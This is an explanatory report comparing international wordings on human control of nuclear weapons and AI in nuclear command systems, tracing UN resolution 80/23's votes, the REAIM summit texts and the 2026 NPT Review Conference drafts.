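# Which states back or resist wording on human control of nuclear weapons

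## What have states been asked to accept about human control of nuclear weapons?

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), should govern the use of nuclear arms. Since 2022, states have been asked to affirm it at the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in the UN General Assembly, and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The United States has also gathered endorsements for a Political Declaration on military AI. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed a version of the principle at a meeting in Lima.

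Few governments object to the general idea of human control. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have made some statement supporting it, as have India and Pakistan, which hold nuclear weapons outside the treaty. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus". It adds that states have no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear-armed states are holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

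The texts differ largely in scope. Some require only that people make the final decision. Others also cover the warnings and advice before that decision and the orders after it, and a 2025 UN resolution covers the whole system for controlling the weapons. A government can therefore accept one text and reject another without contradicting itself.

### From warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders, and pass and carry out orders about nuclear weapons. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list its functions in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands. They use "AI" to mean systems that learn from large datasets, as opposed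 to software that follows rules written in advance.

AI could be used at almost any step in this chain. A model could search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. It could combine those signs with other intelligence to estimate what an adversary is doing, or compare possible responses and advise a leader on them. In peacetime, planners could use it to match weapons to targets. After a decision, software could route the order to the forces and check that it is authentic. In each of these uses, AI can influence the decision or carry it out, but it does not make the decision.

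The two RSIS researchers see several ways for this to go wrong, all of which are possible even if a human gives the final order. Training data for such a setting are scarce, so a model that does well in simulation may fail in real operations and report an attack that is not happening. An adversary could poison the data so that the model misses a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Fast output can also reduce the time for deliberation and diplomacy, and officers under pressure may rely too much on a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's judgement.

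Two phrases used in discussing human control of nuclear weapons come from the debate on autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until that person has authorised the action. The Arms Control Association traces this to a 2012 US Defense Department definition, under which a human operator must select and authorise specific targets. A system with a person "on the loop" can act without permission, but that person supervises it and can stop it. If the operator is distracted or too slow, only the system with a human on the loop goes ahead.

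The phrases do not quite fit NC3, because a program that sorts radar returns does not engage a target. A president can be in the loop at launch while nobody is in the loop when software discards data. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 addressed this by promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The international texts compared below use "human control" instead of "in the loop", usually with a second noun.

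### The wordings side by side

The earliest of these texts, now known as the 2022 pledge, is a sentence in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States dated 29 July 2022 and written for that year's NPT review conference. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024 (REAIM 2024) repeats the pledge almost word for word.

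Two months later, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) included a shorter sentence. The US national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

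| Text | Human role | What the role covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| China–US statement, November 2024 (White House) | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Launch-decision wording |
| 2022 pledge (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Critical-actions wording |
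| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 (REAIM) | "human control and involvement" | The same actions as in the 2022 pledge | Critical-actions wording |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 (UN General Assembly) | "human control and oversight" | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Whole-system wording |

India has also used launch-decision wording like that of the United States and China. In October 2026 its delegate at the UN, Manish Tewari, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

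The texts also differ in who promises what. In the 2022 pledge, the three governments made a commitment about their own arsenals ("we will maintain"). The Seoul Blueprint turned the same words into a general statement that such control is "especially crucial", which a state with no nuclear weapons can also endorse. It added that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. In Lima the two presidents affirmed a "need" for such control, without that qualification. The General Assembly used the verb "demands", but only for the period before the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

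The 2022 working paper does not mention AI. The pledge appears in a list of risk-reduction measures, next to items on crisis decision-making, safe custody of the weapons and secure channels between capitals, and it would apply equally to older kinds of automation. The demand in resolution 80/23 would too, because it covers NC3 systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and so also covers systems without AI.

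### One case under each wording

Suppose a state installs two AI tools in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. One filters early-warning data, discarding signals it classes as noise and sending the rest to duty officers as possible launches. The other ranks the options for responding to those alerts. One night an alert comes through, and the ranking tool puts a limited nuclear strike at the top of its list. The president, with a few minutes to choose, reads the list and orders the strike.

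This arrangement satisfies the launch-decision wording, or very nearly does, because a human made the decision. Only the word "control" leaves room for argument. A president who cannot check the alert and has time to read only the first line of a list has certainly taken a decision, but it is debatable whether that president controlled it. The Lima sentence sets no requirements for information, time or alternatives, so a government could call the arrangement compliant. Tewari's version, which requires only that humans "take" the decision, leaves even less room for objection.

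The critical-actions wording is harder to satisfy, because "informing" covers what happened before the president read anything. The filter determined what the duty officers could see, so it is difficult to argue that it was not critical to informing the decision. Whether the state has kept its promise then depends on what people did at that stage. If officers compare each alert with data from a second sensor and can call up the signals that the filter rejected, they have a fair claim to control and involvement. If the filter deletes signals that nobody looks at and the officers merely forward what is left, the arrangement may well breach the pledge. This applies to missed warnings as well as false ones, since the absence of a warning also informs the leader's decision in a way.

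The ranking tool is harder to judge. Staff are plainly involved if they drew up the options themselves and question the tool's ranking, but not if they pass the list on unread. Much ordinary office practice falls between those two cases, and neither the pledge nor the Blueprint defines "critical" or sets a test for how much involvement amounts to control. Neither text sets up a body to judge, so in practice each government is left to assess itself. The word "executing" raises the same questions about what follows the president's order, for instance if software relays it to the missile crews and no person authenticates it on the way.

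The whole-system wording removes the need to argue over which functions are critical. Both tools need human control and oversight because they are part of NC3, at least as it is usually understood to include early warning (resolution 80/23 does not define NC3). It is unclear how much control and oversight is enough. The resolution does not prohibit AI in NC3, and its reference to systems that integrate AI implies that some will. "Oversight" could mean a supervisor on the loop, who watches the filter's error rate and can switch it off but does not approve individual alerts.

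On that reading, the resolution covers more of the machinery than the 2022 pledge but may require less of people at any single point. The pledge's "involvement" suggests a person who takes part in the action, while the resolution's "oversight" suggests one who watches it. However, "control", which appears in both texts, can be read as already requiring more than watching. The text supports either reading. Each wording is broader than the last but not necessarily stricter, because none specifies how closely a human must attend to each step.

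### The contents of resolution 80/23

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft, A/C.1/80/L.56, to the UN General Assembly on 16 October 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The sponsors built on the narrower promises. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the China–US statement, urges "other similar explicit declarations", and quotes the critical-actions formula as the policy of France and the United Kingdom. The United States had signed the same working paper, but the preamble does not connect it with that formula. The preamble also gives the concern behind the text, which is that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions, shorten the time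 they have, and produce flawed or hallucinated outputs that lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use. The requests are in the four operative paragraphs that follow.

Paragraph 1 contains the demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It names no particular states, so on its face it applies to all nine that have nuclear weapons: the five in the NPT, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The demand is interim, applying "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the Assembly affirms in the preamble that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament.

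Paragraph 2 is more specific but uses a milder verb. The Assembly "urges" any nuclear-weapon state that still lacks a public policy or doctrine on the matter to draw one up and release it. The policy should affirm and "operationalize" commitments that NC3 systems containing AI will remain subject to human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Because the commitments must be operationalized, a one-sentence statement in a speech would not be enough. States should also inform relevant forums of their steps, but voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, which gives governments wide latitude over what they disclose.

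Two phrases in this paragraph are unclear. "Nuclear-weapon States" means five states in NPT usage, but many writers apply it to all nine nuclear-armed states, and the resolution doesn't define it. It is also uncertain when a system "initiates" a decision. In the example above, the president made the choice but faced it because of the filter's alert.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly addresses these gaps by stressing an urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures", to be developed in the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums. It prescribes no timetable or negotiating body. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS name the questions such talks would have to settle: how to define human control, what qualifies as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when states keep their NC3 secret.

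Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026. This lets delegations debate it and submit a new draft, but does not require them to do either.

### What support means in each forum

None of these texts, including the Political Declaration, is legally binding. RSIS notes this about resolution 80/23, despite the word "demands", and The Manila Times (2024) described the Seoul Blueprint as a nonbinding declaration. The 2022 pledge is a statement of policy in a working paper, and the China–US statement is one sentence in an account of a meeting. A state that supports any of these texts makes a political commitment, which the forums record in different ways.

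NPT review conferences work by consensus, so a single state can block a final document. The 2026 conference ended in May without one, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Adopted text carries weight because no party blocked it, though some may not have actively supported it. A working paper doesn't need consensus, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States could publish their pledge on their own authority. They listed it among elements of risk reduction "that the Review Conference could endorse", but Russia, China and every other party present would have had to acquiesce for the conference to adopt the same sentence.

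The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Disarmament drafts go first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. A great power's objection counts for little there. According to the Jiji report, in October 2026 the committee passed a Japanese-led text on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States and France abstaining. Resolution 80/23 also passed by majority, with 118 votes to 9 and 44 abstentions in the United Nations record, although no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A recorded vote shows where each government stood, and delegations may add an explanation of vote, a short statement of their reasons, so the UN record is more informative than a list of signatures.

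REAIM summits produce a text that governments can choose to endorse, without a vote. Nearly 100 countries took part in the Seoul summit and, according to RSIS (2025), more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint. Endorsing the US Political Declaration is also voluntary, and ThePrint reported that South Korean officials said the Blueprint had much of the same content. Governments do not have to explain why they have not endorsed either text. They may object, be indifferent or still be completing their internal process, so a missing endorsement is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against.

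States also endorse each text separately, and the texts change between summits. Spain's Foreign Ministry, which hosted the 2026 summit in A Coruña, presented it as the step from principles to implementation. The resulting document, the Pathways to Action of REAIM (2026), refers to the Seoul Blueprint but has no sentence on nuclear weapons, so a state that endorsed only this text has accepted nothing specific about them. The document's nearest provision is that AI decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with a degree of human involvement that suits the context. That would cover the ranking tool in the example, and also software that helps a battery commander pick a target.

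## Who voted for, voted against, signed or stayed out?

Resolution 80/23 is the only text compared above that has gone to a recorded vote, so it shows most clearly which governments accept wording on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). States voted on it twice, first in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then in the full General Assembly on 1 December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each state's committee vote on the whole text and on two of its paragraphs.

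The Assembly has also passed two resolutions on military AI in general, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The votes on these help distinguish governments that resist any UN text on military AI from those that object only to the nuclear one. The last column of the table covers the outcome text of the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña.

| State | 79/239, military AI (committee, 2024) | 80/58, military AI (Assembly, 2025) | 80/23: paragraph on AI's flaws (committee) | 80/23: paragraph on the 2026 agenda (committee) | 80/23 as a whole (committee) | REAIM 2026 |
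|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| France | For or absent | For or absent | Against | Against | Against | Endorsed |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| United Kingdom | For or absent | For or absent | Against | Against | Against | Endorsed |
| United States | For or absent | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
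| India | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| Israel | For or absent | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not endorsed |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Not endorsed |
| Pakistan | For or absent | For or absent | For | Abstained | Abstained | Endorsed |
| Mexico | For or absent | For or absent | For | For | For (lead sponsor) | Not endorsed |
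| Austria | For or absent | For or absent | For | For | For (sponsor) | Endorsed |
| Japan | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained | For | Abstained | Endorsed |
| Australia | For or absent | For or absent | For | For | For | Endorsed |
| South Korea | Sponsor | For or absent | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Endorsed |

The UN's press accounts of the votes on the two general resolutions name only the states that opposed or abstained, so "for or absent" covers all the others. It will nearly always mean a vote in favour, because only 20 of the 193 members took no part in the 2024 vote and 16 in the 2025 one.

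### The vote on resolution 80/23

In the First Committee, 115 states voted for the draft and 8 against, with 44 abstentions. The eight were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them opposed it again in the General Assembly, where the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic, which had not voted in committee, was the ninth opponent, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Another 22 members took no part in the Assembly's vote.

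Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained in committee. Mennesson and Harjani found it unsurprising that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted no.

The committee almost certainly held this vote on 31 October 2025, the date of its 22nd meeting, where the UN's list places it. The Arms Control Association gives the date as 6 November. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that the committee voted on its drafts over six meetings from 30 October to 6 November, so 6 November is when it finished.

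The abstentions follow alliance lines closely but not perfectly. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in committee: Albania, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Türkiye. The alliance's three nuclear members voted against the draft, so no NATO member voted in favour. In the European Union, the four members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour, 22 members abstained and France voted against.

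The other 15 abstainers were Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, China, Fiji, Georgia, India, Japan, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Pakistan, Serbia, South Korea and Ukraine. They have little in common. Belarus is an ally of Russia, Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the Marshall Islands are a former site of US nuclear tests. An abstention alone is therefore weak evidence of a government's view of nuclear weapons.

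States that have defence treaties with the United States were also divided. Japan and South Korea abstained, while Australia, the Philippines and Thailand voted in favour. Most of the support came from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Ten states joined the six original sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland.

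Two other nuclear votes from the same session give context for these totals. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a compilation by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, reports that the Assembly passed a resolution on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. "Reducing nuclear danger", a resolution India has promoted since 1998, passed by 117 to 50 with 11 abstentions.

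Nearly the same number of governments voted for each of the three texts, but far fewer voted against 80/23 and far more abstained. Totals alone are not proof that the same states were involved each time, but this looks like the usual division over nuclear disarmament, with many sceptics abstaining instead of voting no. If so, 80/23 faced weaker opposition than most disarmament texts without winning many votes beyond the usual supporters of such texts.

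### The separate votes on two paragraphs

A delegation can ask the committee to vote on a single paragraph before it votes on the whole draft. Reaching Critical Will lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on this text or parts of it. The committee voted separately on the sixth paragraph of the preamble and the fourth paragraph of the operative part.

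In the adopted resolution, the sixth preambular paragraph concerns AI's technical flaws, and operative paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda for 2026. The numbering should be the same in the draft, L.56, because the committee's report refers the Assembly to that text. By contrast, the report prints another draft, on autonomous weapons, in full and marks it as orally corrected.

| Resolution 80/23 | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
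|---|---|---|
| Sixth preambular paragraph (AI's technical flaws) | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Operative paragraph 4 (2026 agenda) | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

In committee, seven states voted no all three times: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their vote on operative paragraph 4 is perhaps the most telling. That paragraph only schedules the subject for another year and places no requirements on nuclear arsenals, so a vote against it suggests that a government did not want the Assembly to return to the matter.

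The eighth opponent was a different state each time. South Korea voted against the paragraph on AI's flaws, then abstained on the agenda paragraph and on the whole text. North Korea abstained on both paragraphs and voted against the whole text. Japan, like South Korea, abstained on the whole text, but it also abstained on the paragraph on AI's flaws.

Of the 44 states that abstained on the resolution as a whole, only Japan, Belgium and Canada voted for the paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda. Their votes suggest that they were willing to keep discussing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without accepting this resolution. Pakistan also abstained on the whole, but it voted for the paragraph on AI's flaws and abstained on the agenda paragraph. Switzerland and Cyprus abstained on the flaws paragraph but supported the resolution.

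States never voted separately on the demand for human control and oversight in operative paragraph 1. The roll call therefore doesn't show how many of the nine opponents would have rejected that demand by itself. A government that accepts human control could have voted against the resolution because of something else in the text, and a government that dislikes the demand could have abstained for the sake of its allies.

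### The resolutions on military AI in general

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the draft of resolution 79/239 in 2024, with more than 60 co-sponsors. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, focusing on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the committee approved it by 165 votes to 2. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

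A year later the Assembly passed the follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting against it. The United States, which has the most advanced military AI industry, had not opposed the 2024 text in committee. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against all three AI texts before the Assembly that day: 80/23 (the nuclear text), 80/58 and the resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which passed by 164 votes to 6. They may have opposed 80/23 as much because they dislike UN action on military AI as because of its nuclear wording. France and the United Kingdom opposed only 80/23, so they must object to something specific to that text.

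Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained on the general resolution in both years but voted in committee for the text on nuclear weapons, 80/23. Neither has nuclear weapons, so 80/23 does not apply to their own forces, although that may not be why they supported it. China neither opposed nor abstained on 80/58, but it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, as Poland and Türkiye did.

The committee approved resolution 80/58 by 163 votes to 5 according to Reaching Critical Will, or 166 to 5 according to the Arms Control Association, with five abstentions in both counts. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to both the United Nations and Reaching Critical Will.

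Separate votes on 14 of its paragraphs also drew little opposition. The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia had requested votes on the text or parts of it, but no paragraph drew more than 4 votes against or 11 abstentions in the Assembly. By contrast, each of the two paragraphs of 80/23 drew at least 44 abstentions in the Assembly. Most governments that hesitated over the nuclear text were evidently comfortable with UN language on military AI in general.

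### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

Resolution 80/58 called for informal exchanges in Geneva, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held them on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. He dates the resolution to 5 December 2025, but according to the United Nations account, the Assembly adopted it on 1 December, at the same meeting as 80/23. Governments and nongovernmental organisations attended the exchanges, but the United States did not.

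Most of the discussion was about conventional war. Experts described automatic targeting and decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. One example was Maven, which US forces used earlier in the year to help identify targets in Iran. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make unintended escalation more likely.

Some participants also warned about AI in nuclear command and control, and Klare reports that "numerous participants" insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions on nuclear use. That position is close to the launch-decision wording of the China–US statement and narrower than what 118 states had voted for six months earlier. The exchange produced no vote or list of names, so readers cannot tell from it which governments would go further.

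The participants also considered next steps, ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. They broadly agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to think about steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

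### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome document on the day. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names.

Of these, 24 belong to NATO (every member except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States). Eight more are in Europe and the Caucasus (Armenia, Austria, Cyprus, Georgia, Ireland, Malta, Switzerland and Ukraine) and six are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea). Four are in Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are in Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

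The total is still well short of the 60 or more that endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, both endorsed the first REAIM text, the 2023 Call to Action from The Hague. The United States also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint but China did not, and neither is on Spain's list for 2026. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on that list.

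Most of the 45 states that endorsed REAIM's A Coruña document did not vote for the text of resolution 80/23 in committee in October 2025. Of the 45, 27 abstained, 15 voted for it, France and the United Kingdom voted against, and Armenia did not vote. Only four of the resolution's 16 sponsors (Austria, Chile, Ireland and Malta) have endorsed the A Coruña document, and Mexico, the lead sponsor, has not. Using the REAIM list to measure support for human control of nuclear weapons would therefore leave out most of the governments that voted for it at the UN and include two that voted against.

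The list of endorsing states would be a poor measure in any case, because the REAIM document from A Coruña has no nuclear wording. It notes resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 as relevant developments since Seoul but omits 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as 80/58. It mentions artificial general intelligence and "Artificial Superintelligence" as advances that might outpace testing methods. Its closest reference to nuclear risk is a suggestion that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

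The document is a weak basis for a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. It builds on the Seoul Blueprint and refers to "operationalization of the principles reflected in these documents". Human control of nuclear weapons is one of those principles, so one could argue that the document includes the Blueprint's nuclear sentence by reference. But none of the recommendations that follow puts the nuclear principle into practice, and the document invites states, companies and universities alike to act on them "as applicable". Pakistan's endorsement, for instance, is evidence that it accepts general principles for military AI, but hardly evidence that it has accepted critical-actions wording for its own arsenal.

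Among the REAIM endorsements, those of the Seoul Blueprint bear most directly on nuclear weapons because the Blueprint repeats the 2022 pledge. But governments endorsed the document as a whole and could not vote separately on its nuclear sentence.

The Political Declaration is even less useful for showing which states back or resist wording on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States removed the nuclear clause from the version that other governments later endorsed, so endorsing it commits a state to nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

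### The UN's 2026 session

The provisional agenda for the General Assembly's 2026 session included AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The First Committee planned to accept draft resolutions until 15 October and to vote between 30 October and 6 November.

India's Manish Tewari told the committee on 19 October that the use of AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The committee was voting on nuclear drafts by 27 October, slightly ahead of schedule, when the Jiji agency reported that it had adopted the Japan-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. UA.News, citing The Japan Times in *Komitet ONZ poparł rezolucję Japonii o rozbrojeniu nuklearnym* (2026), expected the full Assembly to take up that resolution in early December.

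A limited search found no record of a vote on AI in NC3 in either the committee or the Assembly between October and December 2026. The sponsors may have chosen not to submit a new draft, or a vote may have taken place without press coverage. The roll call of 31 October 2025 is therefore the most recent one found on human control of nuclear command systems.

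## Why did the 2026 NPT Review Conference drop its wording on human control?

In the General Assembly, 118 states adopted resolution 80/23 even though six nuclear-armed states voted against it. Five months later, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) discussed human control at their eleventh review conference, where a majority is not enough to adopt a final document. The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Early drafts of its final document called for human control over nuclear weapons, and many delegations supported this. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador and the president of the conference, removed the wording on 21 May, the day before the conference closed.

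The conference most likely dropped the wording because Russia objected and Viet was trying to save the rest of the document. It is less certain that Russia was the only objector. The document failed a day later anyway, mainly because of a sentence about Iran.

### The proposals and their supporters

Human control of nuclear weapons was a fairly new subject for NPT meetings. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, a King's College London paper, counts 27 uses of the word "technology" in the draft final document of the 2022 conference, only one of them about how new technologies might affect nuclear risks or disarmament. In that passage, which did not mention human control, the nuclear-weapon states would have promised to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" from disruptive technologies and cyber capacities.

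In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) found the later NPT discussions of AI vague and expected resistance once they reached nuclear command and control. Alvira advised starting with less sensitive technical uses, such as helping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

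The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative might have proposed wording on human control but did not. Its twelve members are Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Its working paper of 25 March, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), has 97 paragraphs and mentions neither AI nor human control. The nearest item, one of eleven risk-reduction measures, is about minimising vulnerabilities from new technologies and cyber capacities, and its wording is almost the same as in the 2022 draft.

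Part of the explanation may be that the members based most of the paper on their earlier ones. They had also split over resolution 80/23 in the First Committee, where Mexico, Chile, Australia and the Philippines voted in favour and six other members abstained. That split made it unlikely that all twelve would sign a paper with strong wording on human control.

The support came from other states, and from Mexico acting outside the group. In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi and Samudra (2026) call this support unusually broad. They name the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. South Korea had abstained on UN resolution 80/23, so the NPT proposals had the backing of at least one government that had not voted for the resolution.

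However, these states endorsed "some version" of the language, and they did not all want the same one. Sethi and Samudra describe the proposals as covering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which would make them whole-system wording. Cambodia made the narrower point that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

### The wording from draft to draft

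Viet circulated his first text, the "zero draft", unusually early, in the second week of the conference. He told the closing meeting that he had put forward four versions. Counting the zero draft, there were five. The last is Rev.4 in the UN's account and CRP.4 in others.

| Draft | Date | Human control | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures against risks from emerging technologies |
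| Rev.1 | 13 May | Probably unchanged | The same, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures against risks from AI |
| Rev.3 | 21 May | None | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| CRP.4 | 22 May | None | The same discussions |

The zero draft's wording on human control matched none of the three types that states had endorsed elsewhere. It applied to nuclear weapons rather than to the launch decision or the NC3 system. The phrase "at all times" made it broader than wording on the launch decision, since it would also cover weapons in storage, in transit and on alert. But it was unclear whether it covered the software that informs a decision. A program that filters early-warning data is not a weapon, so a government could argue that its weapons were under human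 control even if nobody checked the program.

According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the zero draft also referred to measures against risks from emerging technologies. Its examples were the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces and "interference in communications and command and control". The wording on interference concerns outsiders disrupting the system, and would not have required a state to keep people in charge of each part of it.

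The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the draft's wording on human control, while several wanted an explicit requirement for human control of decisions on nuclear use. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Viet partly accommodated the second group in Rev.1 by adding the words "in particular artificial intelligence" to paragraph 60, which dealt with states reducing the risks of emerging technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes the change to several states that had pressed for stronger language on AI in NC3, though the added words mention only AI in general.

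Rev.2 kept both ideas, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis written on 21 May as Rev.3 came out. Its quotation from Rev.2 includes the word "full", which does not appear in the Arms Control Association's paraphrase of the zero draft. Viet may have strengthened the wording slightly, or the paraphrase may have left the word out.

The wording disappeared in Rev.3, where Elbahtimy found no explicit language on human control, only the generic phrase about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Rev.3 no longer named AI, and the topic had become one item in a list of things the nuclear-weapon states might discuss.

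*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) instead lists the loss of the AI language among the changes in CRP.4, the last draft. Rauf is a former IAEA official who served on national delegations to NPT meetings until 2025. Elbahtimy's date is more convincing, because he compared Rev.3 with Rev.2 on the day Rev.3 appeared. His later list of the main deletions in CRP.4, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), does not include AI. Rauf may have been summing up the whole sequence of drafts, since he says that Russia had opposed the language "in earlier drafts".

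### The evidence on who objected

Rauf is also the source for the claim that Russia "alone" opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. He does not quote the Russian statement or say when the delegation made it. Elsewhere in the article, he writes that Russia insisted on language so hedged that it meant nothing. If so, Russia may have offered a weaker sentence before Viet chose to leave the subject out.

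Sethi and Samudra agree that Russia objected and add that it called the reference unnecessary, but they do not say that Russia was the only state to object. Their article and Rauf's both cite Reaching Critical Will's coverage of the conference on other points, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

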